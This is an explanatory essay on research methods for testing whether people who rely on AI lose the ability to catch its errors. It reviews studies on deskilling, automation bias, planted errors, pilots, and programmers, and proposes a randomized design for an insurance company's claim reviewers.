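# Measuring whether people can still catch AI errors in studies of skill loss

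## What it means to test whether people catch AI errors

Deskilling is a person's loss of a skill from relying on a tool that does the work. An older sense of the word concerns jobs more than people. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) connect this sense to Harry Braverman, who in 1974 described how work breaks up into standardized tasks that need less expertise. Both senses apply in medicine. Natali and colleagues describe doctors moving from diagnosing patients themselves to validating an AI system's recommendations, and with less practice they may get worse at diagnosis.

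The loss would be gradual. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that handing any one task to the AI may be reasonable, even efficient, but doing so repeatedly erodes the skill. Trainees who never acquire the skill have a different problem, which UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) lists as "never-skilling".

Studies of deskilling usually take the AI away and test how well people do the work alone. A typical example is a Polish colonoscopy study. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the rate at which experienced doctors in the study found precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though critics dispute this finding. But in many jobs nobody plans to take the AI away. The person stays on as a reviewer, who checks AI output before anyone uses it. The important question is then whether the reviewer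 can still notice that an output is wrong, locate the mistake and correct it.

### Three abilities a study could measure

A person using a calculator may have three separate abilities: doing a sum on paper, getting the right answer from a working calculator, and noticing when the calculator shows a wrong answer. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested the third in *When calculators lie* by programming an on-screen calculator to give false results.

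LaCour and colleagues' first experiment included 240 undergraduates. For half of them the calculator worked properly, and 97.5% correctly worked out how old a woman born in 1942 was in 1994. On a harder problem, dividing a tuition bill by credit hours, 86.7% were right. For the other half the calculator added 15% to both answers, so the woman's age came out as 60 instead of 52. Among students in this group who used the calculator, only 20 of 94 showed any suspicion about the age and 8 of 109 about the tuition. The researchers defined suspicion generously, counting students who entered the correct answer despite the display and those who just typed the calculation in again.

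They then raised the false addition to 120%, which made the woman's age come out as 114. Of the calculator users, 53 of 87 showed suspicion about her age, but still only 16 of 110 did about the tuition. The larger error increased suspicion mainly when the problem was a story about a grandmother rather than a bare subtraction. In a third experiment, a chance to win a gift card for good performance did not make students more suspicious.

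The same three abilities turn up at work. Take an invented insurance company where an AI system drafts decisions on claims and human reviewers check them. A reviewer might:

- decide a claim from the file with no AI available (unaided performance);
- reach the right decision quickly when the AI's draft is right;
- catch a draft that is wrong, for instance one that pays for flood damage the policy excludes.

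Unaided performance gives some indication of whether a person can catch errors, since a reviewer who doesn't know the policy rules can hardly spot a breach of them. In the calculator experiments, students who scored higher on a separate set of mathematics questions were more likely to become suspicious. In the first experiment, each extra point multiplied the odds of suspicion by about 1.2.

But catching an error takes more than knowledge. People taking an unaided test have to work out an answer, whereas a reviewer already has a plausible one on the screen and can approve it without working anything out. To catch the mistake, the reviewer must use their knowledge without being required to, and then trust their doubt enough to overrule the draft. Many of the students who accepted 60 could presumably have subtracted 1942 from 1994 on paper, though LaCour and colleagues did not ask them to.

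*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It reanalyzes data from 1,621 people who answered questions either alone or with fixed AI advice and explanations. On every question where the AI was wrong, the people with advice did worse than the people without it. Advice was randomly assigned, so the two groups should have been about equally able on their own, and the people with advice failed to use an ability they had. They also varied in how readily they deferred to the AI, in some tasks nearly as much as they varied in judgment, and a test without AI cannot detect differences in deference.

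In a second dataset, 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability alone and ability with AI as separate traits and found a correlation of at most 0.64 between them. This is weaker evidence for this point, because ability with AI covers much more than catching mistakes. People also did better with conversation than with fixed advice, improving on their solo results even on questions the chatbot could not solve by itself. How well people cope with a wrong AI seems to depend a good deal on the form its help takes.

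People can also lose the ability to do a task but still catch some errors in it. For example, a reviewer who has forgotten how to calculate a payout from scratch may still see at once that the payout in a draft exceeds the policy limit.

Good performance with the AI switched on also doesn't show that people can catch its errors, if the score mixes right and wrong drafts together. Suppose the insurer's AI gets 950 of 1,000 drafts right, and reviewers leave the correct ones alone. If they catch and fix 40 of the 50 wrong drafts, 990 decisions (99%) end up correct. If they catch and fix only 20, 970 (97%) do. Overall accuracy drops by only two percentage points, even though reviewers catch half as many errors.

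Some proposals for testing professionals don't separate the ability to work without AI from the ability to catch its errors. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, want trainee surgeons to sit regular "AI-off" assessments, and they define independence from AI as knowing how to practice safely "when AI is unavailable or wrong." Switching the AI off creates only the first of those situations, though their fuller framework also includes cases where the AI and an expert disagree, which come closer to the second. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, measure a person's own understanding with the AI off and treat checking as a separate task. They also point out that knowing that AI models make things up is not the same as catching a made-up claim in one's own work under time pressure.

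### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that checking would suffer is much older than today's AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about control rooms in process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Broadly, the operator still has to monitor the automatic system and either take over or call for help when it goes wrong.

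Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. Physical control gets clumsier without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching "may now be an inexperienced one." Knowledge fades too, because people best retrieve what they use often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only through use and feedback on the results. Operators usually have to step in because something unusual has happened, and the job then requires more skill than normal. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their monitors had gained by running the process by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

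Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She added that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear what standard the operator should use to judge those decisions. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

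Bainbridge argues from examples and does not measure decline, and an insurance reviewer's work of reading a draft differs from watching dials. Still, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, which work through many steps with little human direction. They contend that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI wears down the abilities that reliable oversight needs. Theirs is a position paper, so the claim still needs testing.

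Bainbridge describes two processes that lead operators to miss errors. An operator may no longer know how to do the task, or may still know how but have stopped looking. Researchers have studied the second process under separate names.

### Automation bias and complacency

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can mean favoring its suggestion even against contradictory information. This bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong suggestion, like the students who copied 60 from the calculator. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. If the insurer's AI lists three concerns about a claim but leaves out that the customer filed it after the deadline, a reviewer who checks only those three and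 approves the draft has made an error of omission.

Automation complacency is the related habit of checking an automated system too little. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The review describes complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. It found both in experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

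People who miss errors while using an automated aid have not necessarily lost any skill, because an aid can cause missed errors right away, before skill has had time to fade. The study *Automation* compared performance on the same events with and without a decision aid. The omissions were caused by having the aid, not by general carelessness. People with the aid did modestly better on the events it handled properly.

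### Planting errors and counting what people catch

In ordinary work, nobody can measure what share of AI errors reviewers catch, because errors that everybody misses go unrecorded. Researchers therefore plant errors. They collect outputs for which they know the right answer, put a mistake into some, and leave the rest correct. Then they mix the two kinds, give them to reviewers in the usual form, and record the response to each one.

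Suppose an insurance reviewer receives 100 drafts, 20 of them with a planted error, and notices 12 of the 20. The detection rate is 12/20, or 60%. The test includes the 80 correct drafts because a reviewer who objected to all 100 would have a perfect detection rate but be useless. Signal detection measures address this problem by separately estimating how well a reviewer tells wrong drafts from correct ones and how readily the reviewer objects in general.

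Including correct outputs also shows what people do when nothing is wrong. In the first calculator experiment, fewer than 2% of the students with a working calculator retyped the age problem, and none retyped the tuition problem. So when students with the false calculator retyped a calculation, LaCour and colleagues could reasonably attribute it to suspicion rather than habit.

The result depends heavily on what counts as catching an error. In the same experiment, 20 students showed by their actions that they were suspicious on the age problem, but only 4 of the 120 who had the false calculator voiced any suspicion when asked for feedback at the end. A study that relied on the feedback would have reported a catch rate of about 3%.

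Planting errors can also change the behavior under study. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. She wasn't discussing research methods, but reviewers who come across too many planted errors may likewise become warier than usual.

### A low level is not a decline

A study of peer review from before modern AI assistants provides a useful comparison. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, the same three test papers over the course of a trial, each with nine major errors inserted. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. Short training courses made little difference.

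These experts missed about two thirds of the major errors even though no AI was involved, and they got no worse over time. If a study had tested them only once, after a year of working with an AI assistant, readers might easily have mistaken a 29% detection rate for evidence of deskilling.

To show deskilling, a study has to find that AI use causes people to catch fewer errors than they otherwise would have. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define exact comparisons for testing this kind of claim. Their skilling effect compares the unaided performance of people who have just lost the AI after a period of use with that of people who never had it. Their habituation effect compares people who have had the AI all along with people who are using it for the first time. Everyone in the second comparison has the AI,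 so restricting it to cases where the AI is wrong shows whether long use has changed how well people catch errors. Of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 took any account of how behavior changes with repeated use.

For the insurer, the comparison needs a second group of reviewers who spend the year deciding claims without AI and see AI drafts only in the tests. Suppose the AI users catch 60% of planted errors at the end of the year. That figure fits at least three histories:

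| Both groups at the start | AI users after a year | Reviewers without AI after a year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The level was low all along |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | Detection fell, but AI use does not explain it |
| 80% | 60% | 80% | Detection fell among AI users only |

Only the bottom row points to deskilling. In the middle row, something else affected both groups, perhaps a heavier workload or a harder set of planted errors. New employees who start at 60% and stay there don't count as deskilled, because they never performed at the higher level.

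Even the bottom row doesn't show what the AI users lost. They may have forgotten the policy rules, or they may still know them but have stopped applying them to drafts that are nearly always right. Asking the same reviewers to decide some claims without AI would help distinguish these explanations. Reviewers who have forgotten the rules need retraining, but if they still know them, the insurer would do better to change how they check the drafts.

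## Whether checking AI work is lost sooner than doing the work

After a year of reviewing AI drafts, an insurance reviewer might lose the ability to catch a wrong draft before losing the ability to decide a claim alone. A company that tested its reviewers only by switching the AI off would then find that they still decided claims well, and would not notice that they were already letting errors in the drafts through.

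The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Checking work draws on knowledge that people built by doing it.
2. AI takes over the doing, so people stop renewing that knowledge.
3. AI output is usually right, so people who check it meet few errors and get little feedback on the ones they miss.
4. As long as the AI is right, results stay good whether or not anyone could catch a mistake, so the loss stays hidden.

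The first premise matches what some engineers report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior might propose, and said only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Some staff worried about losing the deeper skills needed to both write and critique code.

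There is good evidence that unused skills fade. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people who don't use a skill lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed after about 13 months. The skills studied all involve movement, so the figures are only a rough guide to desk work. But cognitive skills seem to fade faster than physical ones, according to Arthur, Bennett and colleagues' *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), which pooled 53 earlier articles.

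Reviewers see fewer errors as the AI improves. If the insurer's AI gets 5% of drafts wrong and a reviewer handles 20 a day, the reviewer sees about one wrong draft a day. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the reviewer sees about one every two working weeks. Feedback is even rarer, and it is skewed toward underpayments. A customer who is paid too little will probably complain, but one who is paid for excluded flood damage will not, so the reviewer may never hear about that mistake.

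An organization may lose the skill to check work even when its managers see the loss coming. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organization whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker. With a better checker, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is running, and the organization pays for less practice. In their simulation, an organization with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers depend on the values Gan and Gan chose for the illustration. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because, on average, the better checker still saves them money.

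Together, the premises make a reasonable case that checking will decline, but a weaker case that it will decline first. Forgetting the policy rules should harm decisions reviewers make without AI as much as it harms checking. The scarcity of AI errors is a better reason to expect checking to decline first. Reviewers who rarely find an error may stop applying rules they still know, and their scores on a test without AI would not fall.

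### Reasons to doubt it

Reviewers may keep their ability to check AI work because they practice it so often. At 20 drafts a day they make more than 4,000 checks a year, probably far more than the number of claims they could decide by hand. How much this helps depends on how they review each draft. A reviewer who reads the claim file and forms a view before looking at the AI's answer practices both deciding claims and checking the AI's work, while one who skims the draft mostly practices approving it. Bainbridge thought that operators needed to use their knowledge and get feedback on it in order to keep it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that programming skill, but not experience with AI agents, predicted whether people fixed silent errors, which are errors that nothing in the output reveals.

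Checking can also be easier than producing. One engineer Anthropic interviewed praised Claude for any task "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort." If a draft cites the wrong clause, a reviewer can look the clause up, even if they could no longer have named the right one from memory. The ability to catch errors like this should outlast the ability to do the work. But to notice that a draft omits an exclusion, the reviewer has to go through the policy much as if deciding the claim from scratch, which saves little effort and requires nearly all the same knowledge. Which ability is lost first may therefore depend on the type of error.

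Checking may also be a separate skill that people can learn without doing the underlying work every day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training in critical evaluation, which would teach people what kinds of errors to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output. Gan and Gan allow that simulations and designed exercises could replace routine production, and they cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. If such exercises work, people could keep the knowledge they need for checking after AI has taken over the work. But short training courses made little difference to the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers, and Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to keep doing the underlying task regularly without AI.

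Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must follow and authorize as they happen. This reply is weaker for the insurance reviewer, who gets a finished draft and can take time to check it.

### Learning a programming library with and without AI

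*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing oversight skills. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant.

Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Both groups had instructions and web search. The AI group also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

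Shen and Tamkin chose the questions with oversight in mind. Research on computer science teaching gave them four types:

- Debugging, because a person needs it to detect that AI-written code is wrong and to work out why.
- Code reading, because a person has to understand code to verify it before use.
- Concepts, because a person needs them to judge whether code uses the library as its designers intended.
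- Code writing, which they left out. Slips of syntax would have affected the scores, and an AI query or a web search easily fixes those. They also expected low-level writing to matter less as AI coding tools spread.

In Anthropic's own account of the study, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. On either figure the effect is fairly large, about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The group without AI learned more even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI completed.

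The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin plausibly explain this by noting that both groups read plenty of code during the tasks, but the median person without AI ran into three errors and the median person with AI only one. People without AI also met more of the errors that require understanding Trio, and had to fix them unaided. This fits the premise that checking work draws on the skill of doing it, and suggests that making and fixing errors may be the useful part of doing the work. The evidence is thin, because Shen and Tamkin had not registered the breakdown by question type in advance, and with 14 questions across three types, there were only a few of each.

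They also watched screen recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | How they used the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | 3 | Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
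| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | 4 | Had it write everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | 4 | Had it repeatedly find faults or verify their code | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI. The four who had the assistant do their checking scored worst, below even those who had it write everything. But people chose their own way of working, and those who were struggling may have been more likely to turn to the AI for debugging, so the low scores don't establish that delegating the checking does the most harm. The groups are also tiny, and Anthropic says that the analysis does not establish a causal link.

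For the question of which ability is lost first, a bigger limit is that Shen and Tamkin's study tests learning rather than loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes using existing expertise from forming new expertise. Shen and Tamkin studied formation over about an hour and gave a quiz minutes later. An experienced claims reviewer who starts using AI already has expertise, which may fade slowly or hardly at all.

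The other limit is that the quiz had no code-writing questions, so its debugging scores can't be compared with scores for writing code. The people who delegated everything might have fallen even further behind on writing Trio code than on debugging it, in which case their ability to do the work would have suffered more than their ability to check it. A quiz question also makes people examine the code, so the scores don't show who would have noticed a bug unprompted.

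Anyone who repeats the design should watch for cheating. In the first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and in the second, stricter warnings only brought this down to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Pilots are a better test of skill loss, because they had once fully learned the skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand, but they had spent 73% of their hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and keeps track of the aircraft's position.

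Pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. During the arrival phase, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 1 of 48 occasions with the autopilot on. With it off, they did so on 5 of 48 occasions with a flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make, and on 5 of 48 without one. These differences were not statistically significant, though 16 pilots are too few to rule out a modest loss. Only 2 of the 16 said they ever practiced with both aids off. The one clear weakness was in breaking off a landing and climbing away, when pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

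Pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons, a skill none of them still practiced. All but one could tune the equipment and all but one reached the beacon, so they had not forgotten the basic procedure. But 7 of 16 misjudged the point for breaking off the landing, 6 failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and 3 descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Pilots made the serious mistakes when they stopped consulting the chart and stopped working out what had to happen next.

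The last part of the study comes closest to testing error-catching. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults. In 47 of 48 cases, the pilot remarked that something was wrong. With a faulty altimeter, 11 of 16 pilots checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off. With a faulty heading indicator, 10 cross-checked and 9 diagnosed the problem. In the terms used for reviewers, pilots noticed almost every fault but were less reliable at locating and correcting them.

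Practice with puzzling instrument readings during airline training made no difference to how well pilots handled the faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Attention may matter more, since pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This could mean that following along with the automation preserves skill, or that less attentive pilots do worse at everything.

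These results are often useful as a warning about automation, but they don't show that the pilots' skills declined. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation, so the pilots may always have had some of these weaknesses. The numbers of missed headings and missed altitudes also aren't directly comparable, because one task may be harder than the other.

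The study also divides skills differently from the claim about checking. It mainly contrasts controlling the aircraft with thinking about the flight, and the thinking includes navigating by beacon, which is a form of doing. Deciding an insurance case and checking a draft decision are both almost entirely thinking. If cognitive skills are more vulnerable, both of the reviewer's abilities are at risk, and the results from pilots give no reason to expect checking to be lost first.

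### Finding a bug in finished code

More recent evidence from software developers bears on whether people need to have done the work themselves to check it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, and watched 14 developers build a small web application with their usual AI tools. Partway through each session, the researchers asked the developer to explain, fix or change part of what they had just built.

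One junior developer, six months into the job, had checked his application almost entirely by looking at what it showed on screen. He stopped the AI mid-run when he saw its reasoning going wrong, but he could not find a small bug in the finished code. He could evidently catch some errors while following the AI's steps, but not once he had only the result.

When asked about their own application, developers who had written the critical code went straight to the right file, while three others could not find it. But two developers who had typed almost nothing were just as quick, because their teams' shared instructions had made the AI produce code in a structure they already knew. Another knew the code from deliberately reading the name of every function the AI generated. This suggests that the insurer's reviewers might still be able to check drafts after they stop writing decisions themselves,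 if the AI lays out its reasoning in the order they were trained to follow.

Latif and colleagues conclude that developers' understanding of code depended on whether they had written it, read it carefully or shared its conventions, and not on seniority. Their participant list makes the conclusion about seniority less certain, since all three developers who could not find the code were juniors. Careful reading was also more common among senior people in the survey, where about half of those with eight or more years' experience said they read every line of AI-generated code, compared with about one in ten of those with up to seven years. People who said they read carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs (a correlation of −0.53), but both measures were self-reported. Latif and colleagues planted no errors and saw each developer once, so they could not tell whether a developer had lost an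 ability or never had it.

### Results that would settle the order

None of these studies measured how well the same people did the work and checked AI work over time. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) tracked both over three waves, but it measured only how confident people felt. In the third wave, confidence on complex tasks was 63.6% for solving them alone and 59.1% for verifying AI help. People can feel confident of catching errors they would miss, so such a small gap is weak evidence about ability.

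A proper test would give both doing and checking tasks to AI users and to a comparison group working without AI. The tasks should draw on the same rules. If one insurance claim requires a reviewer to apply the flood exclusion unaided, another should have an AI draft that wrongly ignores it. Otherwise, a larger fall in checking scores might only mean that the checking tasks were harder.

In the insurer's case, suppose both groups start at 80% on both tasks, and the reviewers without AI are still at 80% a year later. The AI users' results could then come out in four ways:

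| Planted errors noticed | Claims decided correctly alone | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | Supports it: checking fell while doing held up |
| 80% | 60% | Counts against it: doing fell while checking held up |
| 60% | 60% | Both fell, so the order remains open |
| 80% | 80% | Neither fell within the year |

A fall in both abilities would still be serious, and the argument from shared knowledge predicts it. But a single test at the end of the year could not show which fell first. If the insurer had also tested everyone at three and six months, it might have found that people were worse at detecting errors by three months but worse at unaided decisions only by six, which would support the claim that checking is lost sooner.

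If the AI users got worse at both deciding claims unaided and catching the AI's errors, the insurer could also give them a refresher course on the policy rules and test them again. If their unaided decisions recovered but their error-catching did not, forgetting the rules could not be the only reason they missed errors.

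## Laying out a study that can show a decline

The effect of a year of AI use on one insurance reviewer is the share of planted errors they would catch after a year of checking AI drafts, minus the share they would catch after a year without AI. Nobody can observe both years for the same person, so researchers assign people to the two kinds of work at random and compare averages:

Effect of AI use = (change in detection rate among AI users) − (change in detection rate among people working without AI)

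If AI users' scores fall from 80% to 60% while the other group's fall from 80% to 75%, the effect is −20 − (−5) = −15 percentage points. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, and subtracting the starting scores corrects for any chance difference between them.

Much of the dispute about the Polish colonoscopy study arises because it had no randomly assigned comparison group. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists the objections: the patients seen before and after the AI arrived differed in ways that affect detection, only 19 doctors took part, and two related measures of detection did not fall significantly. Gan and Gan point out that a before-and-after comparison can document a decline but can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, the mix of cases or longer trends.

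Without a comparison group, a study can also miss a loss. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Their unaided scores rose substantially between the first and last phases, but those who had asked for AI help averaged 3.42 correct answers a minute in the last phase, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often, a possibility that random assignment would remove.

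### Three groups and four tests

Suppose the insurer recruits 120 experienced reviewers who have never used AI at work and randomly divides them into three groups of 40. For a year, one group checks AI drafts, one checks drafts written by colleagues outside the study, and one decides claims alone. At months 0, 3, 6 and 12, everyone takes the same kind of test, with 20 drafts that contain a planted error and 60 correct ones. A single reviewer's score on 20 errors is imprecise, so the study relies on group averages.

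The reviewers who decide claims without AI show how scores would have changed if no one had used it. If the insurer rewrites its policies in month 5 and errors become harder to spot, these reviewers' scores should fall too.

The reviewers who check colleagues' drafts have also stopped deciding claims from scratch, but without using AI. Suppose all three groups start at 80%, and after a year the solo group is still at 80%, the group checking colleagues is at 70% and the AI group is at 60%. About half of the AI group's loss would seem to come from checking drafts instead of deciding claims, which could happen with drafts from any source. The other half would come from something about working with AI. It might just be that the AI makes fewer mistakes than colleagues do, so the insurer should record how often each kind of draft is wrong.

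The test at month 0 establishes that the reviewers can catch errors at the start, and the later tests show how quickly they lose that ability. Since an aid can make people less careful right away, a sharp drop by month 3 that then levels off would suggest a change in habits. A steady decline would suggest forgetting, though neither pattern is proof.

The insurer may not want to keep 80 reviewers away from AI for a year. Gan and Gan suggest a stepped-wedge design, in which teams get the tool in random order until all of them have it. At any date, some teams have used it for longer than others. The analysis has to control for calendar time, because more teams have the tool as the study goes on. Once the last team has the tool, the insurer can only compare longer use with shorter use.

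### Testing unaided work at every wave

Each test should also include a few claims, say ten, that reviewers decide from the file without a draft. These claims should depend on the same policy rules as the planted errors. Deciding them may remind reviewers of those rules, so half the reviewers should do this part first and half should do it last.

The insurer can then calculate the effect of AI use separately for checking and for unaided decisions. The solo group is especially important for the unaided calculation because its members practice deciding claims all year and may get better at it. If they do, AI users whose unaided scores stay level have still fallen behind them.

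The test of unaided work, with ten claims, gives a less precise result than the checking test, with 20 planted errors. If checking falls significantly and unaided work does not, the shorter test may have missed a similar loss. The insurer should compare the sizes of the two changes, with their margins of error, before concluding that people lost only the ability to check.

### Labeling the same draft as AI-made or human-made

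Changing the label on a faulty draft helps to separate AI users who have forgotten the rule it breaks from those who know the rule but trust the AI anyway. For each draft, a random half of the reviewers in each group see a note saying that the AI wrote it, and the other half see one saying that a colleague did. Every reviewer sees ten of the 20 planted errors under each label. Someone who has forgotten the flood exclusion should miss the error whichever label the draft carries, while someone who defers to the AI should miss it more often under the AI label.

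Suppose the AI users began at 80% on everything and now catch 60% of planted errors overall, while the other groups have not changed. The same 60% could come from three different patterns:

| Caught under AI label | Caught under colleague label | Unaided claims correct | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 80% | They defer to the AI |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | They have lost knowledge of the rules |
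| 60% | 60% | 80% | They know the rules but examine all drafts less closely |

The bottom row is possible. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the doctors were told it came from an AI. Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate, by about the same amount under either label. In both cases with wrong advice, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis. Many of these doctors may have been deferring to advice in general, so similar scores under the two labels don't prove a lack of knowledge.

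The radiologists also rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label, but they were no better at rejecting it. Software developers show a similar mismatch. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written code. But it also describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision, and the label had no clear effect on their decisions. The insurer should therefore measure what reviewers do with a labeled draft rather than rely on their opinion of the AI.

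Labels can also make people stricter with AI. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Comments with faulty reasoning averaged 3.35 when labeled as human-written and 2.53 when labeled as AI-written, while sound comments got similar ratings under every label. If the insurer's reviewers start out suspicious of AI, growing deference might first appear as a shrinking gap between the shares of errors they catch under the two labels. They might catch 85% of errors under the AI label and 75% under the colleague label at month 0, then 75% under both at month 12. The month 12 results alone would show no sign of deference, so the insurer needs to track how the gap changes and compare this with the change in the other groups.

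Several details affect whether the labels work:

- **Reviewers have to notice them.** Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, and an AI label did not affect their ratings or the number of comments they left. But the label was part of a short message beside the code, and Butler and colleagues did not check whether each engineer had noticed it. Nahar and colleagues did ask people to identify their label, and their main result held among those who got it right. The insurer should save this question for the end of the last test, because asking earlier would draw attention to the labels.
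- **The colleague should have no name or rank.** Butler and colleagues found that engineers rated identical code higher when its author appeared to be senior.
- **Every draft needs a label.** *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which warnings on some items made the unmarked ones more credible.

The same paper describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which an AI label made people trust Airbnb profiles less only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Reviewers who see only AI drafts at work may likewise be warier in a test that mixes human and AI labels. Comparisons between the three groups are fairer because all of them take the same mixed test, but their detection rates may be higher than they would be at work.

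Some of these labels are false, so the insurer should get ethical approval and tell reviewers the truth afterwards. It has to wait until after month 12 to tell them, because reviewers who know that some labels are false will stop believing the labels.

### Practice effects

People tend to score higher when they take a test again. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) pooled 68 studies and found that, compared with the first test, scores were 0.28 standard deviations higher on the second, 0.51 on the third and 0.81 on the fourth, then leveled off. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) covered a wider range of abilities in 122 studies and found no further gains after the third test.

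If the reviewers' detection rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the working memory figures would mean practice gains of about 3, 6 and 10 points at months 3, 6 and 12. The actual gains could be smaller, because practice effects fade as the interval between tests grows, or larger, because checking drafts is a different task from a working memory test. The *BMJ*'s peer reviewers improved by only about four points over three papers, but in *Looks Fine to Me* the share of silent errors that people resolved rose from 27.8% to 51.4% between two rounds.

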